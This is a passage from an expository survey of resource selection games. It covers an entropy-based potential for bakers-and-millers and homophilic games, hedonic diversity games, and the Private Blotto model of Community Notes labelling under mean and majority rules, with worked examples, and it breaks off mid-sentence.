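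If the millers stay where they are, the bakers do play a congestion game. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, write down its potential. A baker in a town with $M$ millers and $B$ bakers has a payoff of $M/B$, so the sum over towns of

$$M\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1B\right)$$

rises by exactly a baker's gain when she moves. The millers have a similar function when the bakers stay put. But a miller who moves changes the values of $M$ in the bakers' function, so neither function works when both types can move.

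Own-type shares themselves fail the symmetry test for an exact potential. Suppose a town has $b$ bakers and $m$ millers, and one more baker and one more miller may join. The miller's arrival lowers the new baker's own-type share from $(b+1)/(b+m+1)$ to $(b+1)/(b+m+2)$. The baker's arrival lowers the new miller's share from $(m+1)/(b+m+1)$ to $(m+1)/(b+m+2)$. The test requires these reductions to be equal, but they are equal only if $b = m$.

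But both shares fall by the same factor. If we replace each player's cost with its logarithm, equal factors become equal differences, so the effects are symmetric. Two players of the same type already affect each other equally. Taking logarithms doesn't change which resource a player prefers, so a potential for the logarithms also works for the original game.

### A potential from the order of arrival

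We can find this potential by letting the players arrive one at a time, as Fabrikant and colleagues do in their proof of Rosenthal's theorem. On arrival, each player records the number of players at her resource divided by the number of her own type there, counting herself in both. If two bakers arrive in a town and a miller follows, they record 1, 1 and 3. If the miller arrives between the bakers, they record 1, 2 and $3/2$. The product is 3 in both cases.

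The order never matters, because the numerators always multiply to $n_s!$ and the denominators to $n_s^1! \cdots n_s^q!$. The product is therefore the multinomial coefficient, which counts the different sequences of types in which the players could have arrived. Alimi and colleagues' potential is the sum of its logarithm over all resources:

$$\Phi = \sum_s \log \frac{n_s!}{n_s^1!\, n_s^2! \cdots n_s^q!}.$$

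Suppose a player of type $t$ moves from resource $x$ to resource $y$. The other resources keep their terms. At $x$, the total and the count of type $t$ each fall by one, which multiplies the coefficient by $n_x^t/n_x$. At $y$, both rise by one, which multiplies the coefficient by $(n_y+1)/(n_y^t+1)$. Hence

$$\Delta\Phi = \log\frac{n_x^t}{n_x} + \log\frac{n_y+1}{n_y^t+1} = \log\frac{1+u_{\text{after}}}{1+u_{\text{before}}}.$$

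If all players want a high ratio of other types to their own, $\Phi$ rises with every improving move, and if they all want a low ratio, it falls. In both cases the game has the finite improvement property and therefore a pure equilibrium. The players' lists of permitted resources may differ in any way, because the calculation doesn't use them.

Alimi and colleagues call $\Phi$ a generalised ordinal potential, but their formula also makes it an exact potential for the game with payoffs $\log(1+u)$. That game is therefore equivalent to a congestion game, by Monderer and Shapley's converse of Rosenthal's theorem, but the congestion game uses artificial resources instead of towns.

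### Bakers and millers in two towns

In an example from Alimi and colleagues, town $v$ has 5 bakers and 7 millers, and town $w$ has 3 of each. A baker who moves from $w$ to $v$ raises her payoff from 1 to $7/6$. The binomial coefficients for $v$ and $w$ are 792 and 20 before the move and 1,716 and 10 after it. Their product rises from 15,840 to 17,160, a factor of $13/12$, which is the value given by the formula, $(1 + 7/6)/(1+1)$.

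If everyone may use either town, that move starts a sequence that empties $w$.

| Move | Bakers and millers at $v$ | Bakers and millers at $w$ | Mover's payoff | Product of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 and 7 | 3 and 3 | | 15,840 |
| Baker to $v$ | 6 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 1 to 7/6 | 17,160 |
| Miller to $v$ | 6 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 2/3 to 3/4 | 18,018 |
| Baker to $v$ | 7 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 8/7 | 19,305 |
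| Miller to $v$ | 7 and 9 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 to 7/9 | 22,880 |
| Baker to $v$ | 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 1 to 9/8 | 24,310 |
| Miller to $v$ | 8 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 to 4/5 | 43,758 |

At the start, a miller could instead move from $v$ to $w$ and raise his payoff from $5/7$ to $3/4$. Then $v$ would have 5 bakers and 6 millers, and $w$ would have 3 bakers and 4 millers. Nobody would gain by leaving either town, so this one move leads to an equilibrium. The product there is 16,170, a local maximum far below the global one.

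With a continuum of players, every allocation that gives both towns the overall mix of 8 bakers to 10 millers is an equilibrium. Rounding the fractional numbers of each type gives the equilibrium just described if the towns have total loads of 11 and 7, but it gives the unstable starting allocation if the loads are 12 and 6.

### Entropy and the number of moves

The link to entropy comes from Stirling's approximation for factorials. If $p_j$ is the share of type $j$ at a resource, the Shannon entropy of the mix is

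$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ of the mix at a resource is zero when only one type is present and highest when all types are equally common. For large $n_s$, the logarithm of the multinomial coefficient is $n_s H$ plus an error of order $q \log n_s$, so $\Phi$ is roughly the sum, over all players, of the entropy at each player's resource. Bakers and millers raise $\Phi$ as they look for the other type, while players who prefer their own type lower it as they separate.

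For a continuum of players, the sum of $n_s H$ is a potential. Its derivative with respect to the amount of type $t$ at a resource is $\log(n_s/n_s^t)$, which equals $\log(1+u)$. The entropy therefore relates to the logarithm of the multinomial coefficient as Beckmann's integral relates to Rosenthal's sum.

$\Phi$ also bounds the number of improving moves players can make. It is never negative and never exceeds $n \log q$, because $n_s$ arrivals can form at most $q^{n_s}$ sequences of types. On an improving move, the ratio inside the logarithm (inverted if players want a low ratio) is a fraction greater than 1, with a whole-number numerator and a whole-number denominator of at most $n^2$. The fraction is therefore at least $1 + 1/n^2$, so $\Phi$ changes by at least $1/(n^2+1)$.

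Every sequence of improving moves therefore ends within $(n^2+1)\,n\log q$ moves, which is of order $n^3 \log q$. For the eighteen bakers and millers, the bound is about 4,055 moves, compared with 262,144 possible allocations. Checking for an improving move takes little time at each step, so following improving moves finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

### The earlier algorithm for bakers and millers

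If everyone can go anywhere, the bakers and millers have an obvious equilibrium with all of them in one town. Krogmann and colleagues studied the harder case in which each baker has her own list of permitted towns but the millers remain free. They proved that an equilibrium exists with a three-stage algorithm:

1. Pick the town that the most bakers can reach and put all of those bakers there. Repeat with the remaining bakers and towns.
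2. Add the millers one at a time, each in the town that is then best for him.
3. Keep the millers in place and move the bakers to the allocation that maximises the bakers' own potential.

Most of the proof shows that the millers still don't want to move after the third stage, and it relies on the millers being free to use any town. Krogmann and colleagues left open whether the game has a potential and whether the millers could have restricted lists too. The entropy potential exists whatever the lists are, which settles both questions. The earlier algorithm runs in time of order $n^3$ and is still faster for the case it covers.

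The algorithm also always finds an equilibrium in which the number of bakers with a miller is within a factor of about 3.2 of the highest possible. Improving moves do not guarantee this. Suppose there is one miller, and each baker can use either a shared town or a village of her own. If every baker is in her own village and the miller is in one of them, nobody gains by moving, but only one baker can buy flour. If everyone met in the shared town, all the bakers could.

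Here too, a potential may not exist when weights are unequal. Krogmann and colleagues give a cycle of seven improving moves in a game where the bakers have different weights and the millers don't. The arrival argument fails because the product of the recorded ratios now depends on the order of arrival. Suppose each player records the total weight present divided by the weight of his own type, and there are bakers of weight 1 and 2 and a miller of weight 1. The product is 4 if the miller arrives last, and $8/3$ if he arrives first and the heavier baker last.

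### Players who prefer their own type

*Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues, 2023) studies players of two types, red and blue, who want company of their own type, such as sports fans choosing a pub to watch a match. A player's payoff is the share of users at her resource who are of her type, up to a tolerance threshold $\tau$. If $\tau = 0.6$, she is fully satisfied once 60% of the users are of her type.

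Total satisfaction is not a potential for this game, because a player's move can harm others by more than she gains. Suppose $\tau = 1$, and a red player leaves a pub with two red players (including her) and three blue players for one with a single blue player. Her own-type share rises from $2/5$ to $1/2$, but total satisfaction falls from 3.6 to 3.5. The product of multinomial coefficients falls from 10 to 8, which multiplies it by her old share divided by her new one.

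Gadea Harder and colleagues proved that improving moves always end if $\tau$ is at most one half. They added up the size of the larger type at each resource. This sum never falls when a player improves, but it may stay the same, so they used a sorted list of payoffs to show that moves that leave the sum unchanged can't go on forever. For larger $\tau$, they conjectured that improving moves end but proved only that there is an allocation in which no player can more than double her payoff.

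Alimi and colleagues confirm the conjecture for every $\tau$. The threshold can make a player indifferent between two shares, but it never makes her prefer the lower one. Any move that raises her capped payoff also raises her actual share, so it lowers $\Phi$. The same argument gives a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium and extends to more than two types.

An equilibrium for a continuum of players may fail to be a pure equilibrium for whole players, even when all its loads are whole numbers. Suppose two pubs each have one red and one blue player. If a continuum of infinitesimal players replaced each of them, nobody would gain by moving, because both pubs would offer the same mix. But a whole red player who moves adds herself to the red player already at the other pub, so she gains by raising the red share at her pub from $1/2$ to $2/3$.

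Gadea Harder and colleagues use "impact-blind" for players who ignore this effect and compare only current shares, as members of a continuum would. Impact-blind players always have an equilibrium, and total satisfaction at $\tau = 1$ is a potential for them. Bakers and millers have the opposite incentive, because a whole player who moves makes her destination worse for herself. If all their towns have exactly the same mix, the allocation is a pure equilibrium.

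### When only one type wants company

A type-composition game requires everyone to want the ratio to move in the same direction. Without this requirement, one red player might want to be alone while one blue player wants to be with her. She leaves whenever the blue player joins her, and the blue player then follows. *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (Boehmer and Elkind, 2019) uses this pair as its example of a game with no stable outcome.

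The product of coefficients is 1 when the two players are apart, because each resource then has only one possible sequence of types. It rises to 2 when the blue player joins the red one and falls back to 1 when she leaves. Blue's improving moves raise $\Phi$ and red's lower it, so $\Phi$ can't be a potential for both.

### Groups with a preferred ratio

In *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Bredereck, Elkind and Igarashi, 2019), red and blue players divide into groups. Each player cares only about the fraction of her group that is red, but players can differ in which fractions they prefer. At a conference dinner, for example, some junior researchers may want to relax with other juniors while others hope to meet senior people. A division into groups is Nash stable if nobody would rather join another group or be alone. Such a division is a pure equilibrium of the game in which the groups are the resources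 and an empty one is always available.

When everyone has the same extreme preference, a Nash stable outcome is easy to find. If all players want only their own type, each can be alone. If all want the other type and there are equal numbers of each, they can form mixed pairs. With arbitrary preferences, a Nash stable outcome may not exist, as the example of the two players in the chase shows.

Boehmer and Elkind prove that deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if each player approves of at most four fractions of red players in her group and disapproves of the rest. Their proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given list of three-element sets cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a blue player, and each set is assigned its own red fraction, starting with $5/8$, $7/10$ and $11/14$. A blue player most prefers the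 fractions assigned to the sets that contain her element, followed by an all-blue group.

A group that is $5/8$ red must have at least three blue players, because the fraction is in its lowest terms. The only blue players who accept that fraction are the three from the first set, so they must all be in the group. The same reasoning applies to the other fractions. For each possible size of an all-blue group, the game has a red player who wants to join a group of exactly that size, and the blue players would then leave. An outcome that leaves blue players outside the groups for their sets is therefore not stable, and a Nash stable outcome exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

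Boehmer and Elkind solve the problem in polynomial time when the smaller type has a fixed number of members, though the exponent of $n$ grows with that number. *Hedonic Diversity Games* (Ganian, Hamm and colleagues, 2022) shows that this growth is unavoidable under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

Another remedy is to let a group's members refuse newcomers. An outcome is individually stable if no player can do better by joining a group whose members would all accept her. In the chase, the red player would refuse the blue one, so the outcome where they stay apart is individually stable.

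Boehmer and Elkind prove that with two types an individually stable outcome always exists and is easy to compute. Their algorithm first forms the largest possible group with equal numbers of red and blue players, drawn from those who like an even mix at least as much as a group of their own type. It then admits other players one at a time, as long as the newcomer gains and no member objects, and the remaining players each stay alone.

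With three types, there may be no stable grouping even if groups can refuse newcomers. Suppose a red, a blue and a green player each prefer any pair to being alone, and being alone to a group of three. Red likes blue's company best, blue likes green's and green likes red's. Whenever two are together, one would rather be with the third, who is alone and would accept. If a player also needs permission from the group she leaves, each move helps her and harms nobody in either group, so moves always end, as *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2025) notes.

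### When everyone wants the same mix

The players in the chase want different things, but stability can also fail when all players have the same ideal, as *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* (Zeiler, 2024) shows. In Zeiler's model, every player wants her own type to make up the same share $\Lambda$ of the users at her resource, and her payoff falls as the actual share moves away from $\Lambda$ in either direction. A resource with only one type is worth nothing to its users.

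Suppose everyone wants an even mix, so $\Lambda = 1/2$. Two pubs each have two red players who can't go elsewhere. One more red player and one blue player can each choose either pub.

| Where the two movers are | Blue player's own-type share | Red player's own-type share | Who moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pub | 1/4 | 3/4 | Blue, for a share of 1/3 |
| Different pubs | 1/3 | 1 | Red, for a share of 3/4 |

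The blue player always wants to leave the red one, and the red player always wants to follow, so there is no pure equilibrium. Each wants her own type's share to be closer to one half. The blue player is in the minority, so she moves to raise her type's share, while the red player is in the majority and moves to lower hers. The product of coefficients alternates between 4 and 3. If both players could split, an even division between the pubs would be an equilibrium, as in the original chase.

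Whether such games exist depends on $\Lambda$ and on which players can reach which resources. If the links between players and resources form a single cycle, each resource is open to two players. When two players of different types share a resource, each type makes up exactly half and neither player ever leaves, so everyone moves at most once. Zeiler proves that if $\Lambda$ is at most one half, improving moves always end in a binary tree, where the links contain no cycle and each resource is open to at most three players.

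For every $\Lambda$ above one half, he gives a binary tree with no equilibrium. A red player chooses between two towns that each have one blue resident. Each of two blue players can join her in one of these towns or stay in a place with two red residents. If a blue player joins the red player, the red player's share drops from $1/2$ to $1/3$, so she moves to the other town. The blue player is left with only her own type and goes back to the place with two red residents, and the other blue player then does the same in the second town. The games of Gadea Harder and colleagues avoid this because a player is always satisfied with company entirely of her own type.

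For general patterns of access, Zeiler finds a threshold that depends on the largest number of players, $d$, who can reach any one resource. If $d$ is more than 3 and

$$\Lambda > \frac{d-1}{d^2-d-1},$$

some game has no pure equilibrium. The threshold is $3/11$ for $d=4$ and $9/89$ for $d=10$. He leaves open what happens at or below it, after showing that several standard arguments fail there.

When $\Lambda$ is that small, a player never gains by moving to a resource where her own type has a larger share. Every improving move therefore lowers her own type's share and raises the entropy potential $\Phi$, as it does for the bakers and millers, so improving moves end at a pure equilibrium.

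## Costs set by the mix of types across all resources

A miller who leaves a town no longer cares how many bakers live there. In other settings, players care about every resource, including those they don't use. On the social network X, for example, volunteers attach notes to misleading posts through a tool called Community Notes. A volunteer has time to work on only a few posts, but she also cares what the notes on other posts say.

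Donahue and Kleinberg (2025), in *Private Blotto*, model this as a game with two types of player, A and B, who hold different viewpoints. There are $M$ items, such as posts, and each player labels exactly one. The name comes from Colonel Blotto, a game Émile Borel proposed in 1921, in which two commanders distribute soldiers over several battlefields. In Private Blotto, each soldier chooses her own battlefield.

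Under the mean rule, the outcome on an item is the average viewpoint of the players who label it. A player's cost for the item is the distance between that outcome and her own viewpoint. If the distance between the two viewpoints is 1, an item with $a$ players of type A and $b$ of type B costs every A player $b/(a+b)$ and every B player $a/(a+b)$. An A player's total cost is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{b_i}{a_i+b_i},$$

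wherever she is herself. An item that nobody labels costs everyone a penalty $c$. Donahue and Kleinberg show that if there are at least as many players as items and $c$ is at least one half, we can ignore allocations with an empty item. Until the last part of this section, we assume that both conditions hold.

The one-item limit is a simplification. Research that Donahue and Kleinberg cite found that the most common number of notes per volunteer is one, but the median is five.

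### Leaving an item without escaping its cost

In a congestion game, a driver who leaves a road no longer pays for it. In Private Blotto, a player who leaves an item still pays for it, and her departure makes its outcome worse for her if the other type is present. When an A player leaves an item with $a$ and $b$ players of the two types, her cost for that item rises by

$$\frac{b}{a+b-1} - \frac{b}{a+b} = \frac{b}{(a+b)(a+b-1)}.$$

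When she joins an item that already has $a$ and $b$ players, her cost for it falls by

$$\frac{b}{a+b} - \frac{b}{a+b+1} = \frac{b}{(a+b)(a+b+1)}.$$

A player gains by moving if the cost falls more at the item she joins than it rises at the item she leaves. An A player who shares an item only with other A players does not raise the cost there by leaving, so she always gains by joining an item that has a B player.

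All players of the same type have the same cost, so a move that helps one of them helps them all. An A player's cost and a B player's cost always add up to $M$, because the two types' shares of each item add up to 1. Any move that lowers one type's cost therefore raises the other's by the same amount. If only the A players move, their common cost is a potential, and likewise for the B players. But neither cost is a potential for the whole game, because it rises whenever a player of the other type makes an improving move.

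### The fractional theorem

Suppose now that players are splittable, so each can divide her effort among items in any proportions. We cannot use a continuum of players instead, because each would be too small to change any outcome and would bear the cost of every item wherever she was. No player would ever have a reason to move, so any allocation with no empty item would be an equilibrium.

Items may also differ in importance. Let item $i$ have weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to 1. The A players want to maximise their total share,

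$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+b_i},$$

and the B players want to minimise it. A little more A effort on item $i$ raises $S$ at the rate $w_i b_i/(a_i+b_i)^2$, and a little more B effort lowers it at the rate $w_i a_i/(a_i+b_i)^2$. In equilibrium, the first rate must equal the same number $\lambda$ on every item, because otherwise an A player would shift effort to an item with a higher rate. In the same way, the second rate must equal some number $\mu$ on every item.

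Dividing the two rates gives $b_i/a_i = \lambda/\mu$, so every item has the same mix of types. Adding them gives

$$\frac{w_i}{a_i+b_i} = \lambda+\mu,$$

so the total effort on each item is proportional to its weight. With $N_a$ players of type A and $N_b$ of type B, the loads are therefore

$$a_i = w_i N_a, \qquad b_i = w_i N_b.$$

In equilibrium, no item has players of only one type. If one did, those players could move some of their effort to an item where the other type is present, without losing any of the first item.

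The second derivative of $S$ is $-2w_ib_i/(a_i+b_i)^3$ in $a_i$ and $2w_ia_i/(a_i+b_i)^3$ in $b_i$, so $S$ is concave in the A players' loads and convex in the B players' loads. Neither team can therefore improve on an allocation where its rates are equal, which confirms that the proportional allocation is an equilibrium. This allocation is a saddle point of $S$. Unlike a minimum, a saddle point may disappear when allocations must be whole numbers.

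### Three against one

Suppose three A players and one B player label two items of equal weight. The fractional equilibrium puts 1.5 units of A effort and 0.5 units of B effort on each item. If players are indivisible and each item has at least one player, only three allocations are possible, not counting swaps of the items or of players of the same type.

| Item with the B player | Other item | Each A player's cost | B player's cost | Improving move |
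|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | three A | 1 | 1 | An A player joins B: 1 to 1/2 |
| one A and B | two A | 1/2 | 3/2 | An A player joins B: 1/2 to 1/3 |
| two A and B | one A | 1/3 | 5/3 | B joins the lone A player: 5/3 to 3/2 |

The move in the third row leads back to the second row with the items swapped, so the players alternate between these two rows forever and the game has no pure equilibrium. One of the A players is always not needed on her item, so she moves to the B player's item. The B player then moves away because one A player is easier to balance than two.

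The entropy potential for bakers and millers does not work here. The product of multinomial coefficients rises from 2 to 3 when the A player moves to an item where her type has a smaller share, then falls back to 2 when the B player moves to one where his type has a larger share.

### Every stable allocation is nearly proportional

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that under the mean rule, with items of equal weight, the number of players of each type on an item in any stable allocation is within 1 of the proportional number, $N_a/M$ or $N_b/M$. This needs proof because, as they point out, the whole-number minimum of a convex function can be arbitrarily far from its real-number minimum. In the congestion game with 55 players, the equilibrium load on the cheap resource was 5 higher than the fractional load.

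The proof compares two items. Suppose one has $T$ players and the other has $t$, where $T \ge t+2$, and the A players' share of the fuller item is at least as large as their share of the emptier one. Then the B players' shares of the fuller and emptier items, $\beta$ and $\beta'$, satisfy $\beta' \ge \beta$. If an A player moves from the fuller item to the emptier one, her cost falls by $\beta'/(t+1)$ at the destination and rises by $\beta/(T-1)$ at the item she left. Since $t+1 \le T-1$, the fall is at least as large as the rise, and strictly larger except in a few borderline cases that need a separate check. If instead the B players' share is larger on the fuller item than on the emptier one, the same argument applies to them. Similar comparisons cover items whose totals are equal or differ by 1.

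The proof shows that if both types are present, any two items in a stable allocation differ by at most one A player and at most one B player. So each type's load on every item is its proportional load rounded up or down.

This makes candidates for an equilibrium easy to list. Suppose 25 A players and 13 B players label ten items. Each item must have 2 or 3 A players and 1 or 2 B players, so five items get an extra A player and three get an extra B player. The items are interchangeable, so the allocations differ only in how many items get both extras, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. That leaves four cases to check instead of $10^{38}$ assignments.

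The theorem does not guarantee that any candidate is stable. In the three-against-one game, neither of the two candidates, shown in the second and third rows of the table, is stable.

### Odd numbers on two items

The same failure occurs in groups of any size. Suppose there are $2k+1$ A players, $2l+1$ B players and two items of equal weight, where $k$ and $l$ are different. By the theorem, a stable allocation would have to put $k+1$ A players on one item and $k$ on the other, and $l+1$ B players on one item and $l$ on the other. This leaves two patterns:

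- The two extra players are on different items, and each item has $m = k+l+1$ players.
- The two extra players are on the same item, which has $m+1$ players, and the other has $m-1$.

Suppose the extras are on different items and an A player leaves the item with $l$ B players for the one with $l+1$. This puts the extras together. Her cost falls by $(l+1)/(m(m+1))$ at her destination and rises by $l/(m(m-1))$ at the item she left, so her net gain is

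$$\frac{l+1}{m(m+1)} - \frac{l}{m(m-1)} = \frac{k-l}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

This is also the difference in the A players' total share between the two patterns. If $k > l$, the A players do better when the extras are together, and the B players do better when the extras are apart. An A player can bring the extras together by joining the item with the extra B player, and a B player can separate them by moving to the other item. If $k < l$, the roles are reversed. In either pattern, one type gains by switching to the other pattern, so neither is stable.

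| A players | B players | A's share, extras together | A's share, extras apart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 + 1 | 1/2 + 1 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 3 | 3/5 + 2/3 | 3/4 + 2/4 | 1/60 |
| 7 | 3 | 4/6 + 3/4 | 4/5 + 3/5 | 1/60 |
| 3 | 5 | 2/5 + 1/3 | 2/4 + 1/4 | −1/60 |

The difference shrinks as the groups grow, but it is never zero when $k \ne l$, so there are arbitrarily large games with no pure equilibrium. Donahue and Kleinberg prove this using odd numbers that are exactly two apart. *Private Blotto* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023), a longer version of the paper, includes the proofs. Its denominators for the costs after each move are slightly wrong, but the conclusion is correct.

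If $k = l \ge 1$, the two patterns give the same shares and both are stable. A game with three A players and three B players therefore has an equilibrium, but a game with five A players and three B players does not.

The argument extends to any number of items of equal weight. Suppose $M$ divides neither group's size, and let $k$ and $l$ now be $N_a/M$ and $N_b/M$ rounded down. If $k > l$, the A players want to maximise the number of items that have both an extra A player and an extra B player, and the B players want to minimise it. In every candidate allocation, at least one type can change this number in its favour by moving one player, so there is no equilibrium unless $k = l$. The 25 A players and 13 B players on ten items have $k = 2$ and $l = 1$, so none of their four candidate allocations is stable.

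A pure Nash equilibrium therefore often fails to exist under the mean rule. When the groups are large, about a quarter of all pairs of group sizes meet this condition with two items, and about 81% do with ten.

### A small minority

Group sizes that divide evenly among the items can also fail. Suppose one A player faces four B players on two items. The only candidate for a stable assignment puts two B players on each item and the A player on one of them. The B players' total share is then $2/3 + 1$. If a B player from the other item joins the A player, this total rises to $3/4 + 1$, so the assignment is not stable.

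A game with two items, one A player and three or more B players never has an equilibrium. If the item without the A player has at least two B players, one of them can join her at no loss. If it has only one, she shares her item with at least two B players and would do better to switch items.

Larger minorities can be stable if the groups are not too unequal. Three A players and eight B players have an equilibrium, with four B players on each item. With ten B players there is no equilibrium. The only candidate puts five B players on each item, with two A players on one and one on the other. The B players' total share is then $5/7 + 5/6 \approx 1.548$, and it rises to $6/8 + 4/5 = 1.55$ if one of them moves to the item with two A players. The B players are split evenly in this candidate, but the three A players can't be, and the B players gain when one of them moves to the item with the extra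 A player.

### Items of unequal weight

The fractional theorem gives a proportional equilibrium for any weights, but with indivisible players, whether a stable allocation exists depends irregularly on the weights. In the longer version of their paper, Donahue and Kleinberg show which combinations of group sizes have a stable allocation for two items with various weights. Once the weights are unequal enough, every combination has one.

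They also prove that for any group sizes, some weights make an allocation stable in which one A player is alone on the light item and everyone else is on the heavy one. The lone player can't leave without emptying her item, and another A player who joined her would add nothing there. Only a B player might want to move to the light item, and he doesn't if

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} < \frac{2(N_a-1)}{(N_a+N_b-2)(N_a+N_b-1)},$$

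where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the heavy and light items. For three A players and one B player, the right side is $2/3$. An equilibrium therefore exists if the heavy item has more than 60% of the total weight. At exactly 60%, the B player is indifferent and the allocation is still stable.

Making the weights more unequal can also leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose five A players and two B players label two items. With equal weights, an allocation with one B player on each item, three A players on one item and two on the other is stable. If one item has three times the weight of the other, no allocation is stable, and four of the allocations form a cycle.

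| Heavy item | Light item | Each A player's cost | Next move | Cost after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 A, 1 B | 2 A, 1 B | 0.271 | B player to the heavy item | 0.300 |
| 3 A, 2 B | 2 A | 0.300 | A player to the heavy item | 0.250 |
| 4 A, 2 B | 1 A | 0.250 | B player to the light item | 0.275 |
| 4 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 0.275 | A player to the light item | 0.271 |

The costs here are averages weighted by importance, so a B player's cost is 1 minus an A player's cost, and B players gain when the cost in the table rises. Each of the other allocations with no empty item also has an improving move. If the heavy item is four times as important, the allocation in the third row becomes stable. A B player who moved to the light item would then lower his type's share from about 0.267 to 0.260. (With unequal weights, the penalty for an empty item must be larger than before to ensure that players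 fill both items.)

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that stable allocations are nearly proportional, but their proof requires equal weights. With unequal weights, every stable allocation they computed was also within one player of each type's proportional load, and they conjecture that this always holds.

### The majority rule

Donahue and Kleinberg compare the mean rule with a median rule. With two types, the median rule sets the outcome for each item to the viewpoint of the type with more players there. A tie gives an outcome halfway between the two viewpoints. A player's cost for an item is therefore 0 if her type has the majority there, one half if the types tie and 1 if her type is in the minority.

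If the leading type on each item is ahead by at least two players, no single move can change any outcome, so the allocation is stable. With more than $2M$ players, a stable allocation always exists. We can usually build one by putting at least two players of a single type on each item. If there is only one B player, we can instead put at least two A players on every item, so that the B player can't force a tie on any of them.

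With fewer players, an equilibrium may not exist. For example, three A players and one B player on two items have no equilibrium under this rule either. When B shares an item with one A player, the outcome is a tie, which an A player from the other item can break by switching items. When B shares an item with two A players, B loses both items but can force a tie by joining the lone A player.

If A is the larger type and there are at least as many players as items, there is no equilibrium exactly when

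$$N_a + N_b \le 2M \quad\text{and}\quad 1 \le N_b \le N_a - M,$$

except that an equilibrium exists if the total is $2M$ and both numbers are even. In that case, each item can have two players of the same type. Donahue and Kleinberg describe the region slightly differently. They require $N_b < N_a - M$, which would leave out the three-against-one game, and their definition does not make the exception for even numbers. The corrected region is still bounded. It contains one pair of group sizes for two items, three against one, and two pairs for three items, four against one and five against one.

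The majority rule therefore guarantees stability for large groups, but the stable allocations can be very uneven. Suppose 100 A players and 100 B players label ten items, with two A players on each of nine items and the remaining 82 A players and all 100 B players on the tenth. No single player can change any outcome, so this allocation is stable. Under the mean rule, the only stable allocation has ten players of each type on every item.

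Donahue and Kleinberg measure unevenness by misallocated effort, which is the sum, over all types and items, of the distance between the type's load on the item and its proportional load. In the uneven example, this is 144 for the A players and 180 for the B players, or 324 in total. They prove that stable allocations under the mean rule have misallocated effort of at most $2M$, regardless of the number of players. Because the loads are roundings of the proportional ones, it is at most $M$, or 10 in this example. Under the majority rule with at least $2M$ players, they show that the worst-case misallocated effort is at least a quarter of the number of players.

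The paper concludes that a platform should prefer something like the majority rule if it mainly wants a stable allocation, and something like the mean if it mainly wants to spread effort evenly. The measure assumes that posts of equal weight deserve equal attention. The rules that Community Notes uses are more complicated than either. The mean rule's guarantee also applies only to stable allocations, which don't exist for many group sizes.

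### Commanders and individual players

The uneven allocation is stable only because players move one at a time. If two B players moved together from the crowded item to one with two A players, they would force a tie there and still win the item they left. A commander who controlled all the B players would make this move. Under the majority rule, players can gain by moving together even when none would gain by moving alone, because the first to arrive may change nothing while the next forces a tie.

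Under the mean rule, each extra A player on an item lowers the A players' cost by less than the one before, so if no transfer of a single player helps, no combination of transfers does either. The pure equilibria are therefore the same whether each type consists of independent players or has one owner who places all its units, as in an integer-splittable game. The three-against-one game would still have no pure equilibrium if the players on each team coordinated.

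When no stable allocation exists, players may have to randomise, and coordination within a team can then matter. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) studies a related game in which a majority and a minority disagree on several issues. Each member has as many votes as there are issues and may divide them freely, and the side with more votes on an issue wins it. The minority can win some issues by concentrating its votes, but the majority could win those too if it knew which they were, so minority members need to choose their targets unpredictably.

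Casella and colleagues show that independent players generally can't reproduce a commander's randomised plan. In the equilibria they consider for the game between commanders, each side's total on an issue has a nearly uniform distribution, which the sum of many independent choices doesn't have. In their laboratory experiments, the minority still did about as well as theory predicts, although the players' strategies differed from the equilibrium ones. It won 25% of the issues when it was half the majority's size and 33% when it was two thirds.

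### More items than players

If there are more items than players, some items stay empty, and the existence of a pure Nash equilibrium depends on the penalty $c$. Suppose three A players and one B player choose among at least five items of equal weight. Under the mean rule, an A player who joins the B player on an item reduces her cost there, but she may leave her own item empty. The reduction is $1/2$ for the first A player to join, $1/6$ for the second and $1/12$ for the third. These reductions determine which allocation is stable.

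| Penalty for an empty item | Stable allocation |
|---|---|
| up to 1/12 | all four players on one item |
| between 1/12 and 1/6 | none |
| from 1/6 to 1/2 | B with one A player, the other two on separate items |
| 1/2 or more | everyone on a separate item |

In the second row, two A players want to share an item with B, but the third would rather keep her own item. B then moves to the third player's item, which raises his type's share from $1/3$ to $1/2$. One of the two A players he left follows him, so B again shares an item with two A players while the remaining A player is alone on another.

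Donahue and Kleinberg prove that whenever there are at least four players and more items than players, some viewpoints and penalties leave the game without an equilibrium under either rule. With two players, an equilibrium always exists. With three players and at least four items, one always exists under the mean rule but may not under the majority rule.

For example, suppose two A players and one B player face a penalty between 0 and $1/2$ under the majority rule. If all three are on separate items, an A player joins B to force a tie. The other A player then joins them to win the item. B now has no influence there, so he leaves for an empty item, which removes one penalty. One of the two A players then moves to an empty item, because the other can hold the old one alone, and all three are on separate items again.

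Under both rules, a penalty of at least one half makes it stable for every player to label a separate item. Donahue and Kleinberg suggest that a platform could raise the penalty by drawing attention to posts that still need notes.

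## How close to stable a rounded allocation gets

A rounded allocation that isn't an equilibrium may still come very close to one. If moving costs a player more than she would gain by it, she stays, so an allocation in which every possible gain is small can last as long as an exact equilibrium. An approximate equilibrium allows gains up to a stated limit, which can be an amount $\varepsilon$ or a factor $\alpha$. For every player $i$ and every strategy $t_i$ open to her, the conditions are

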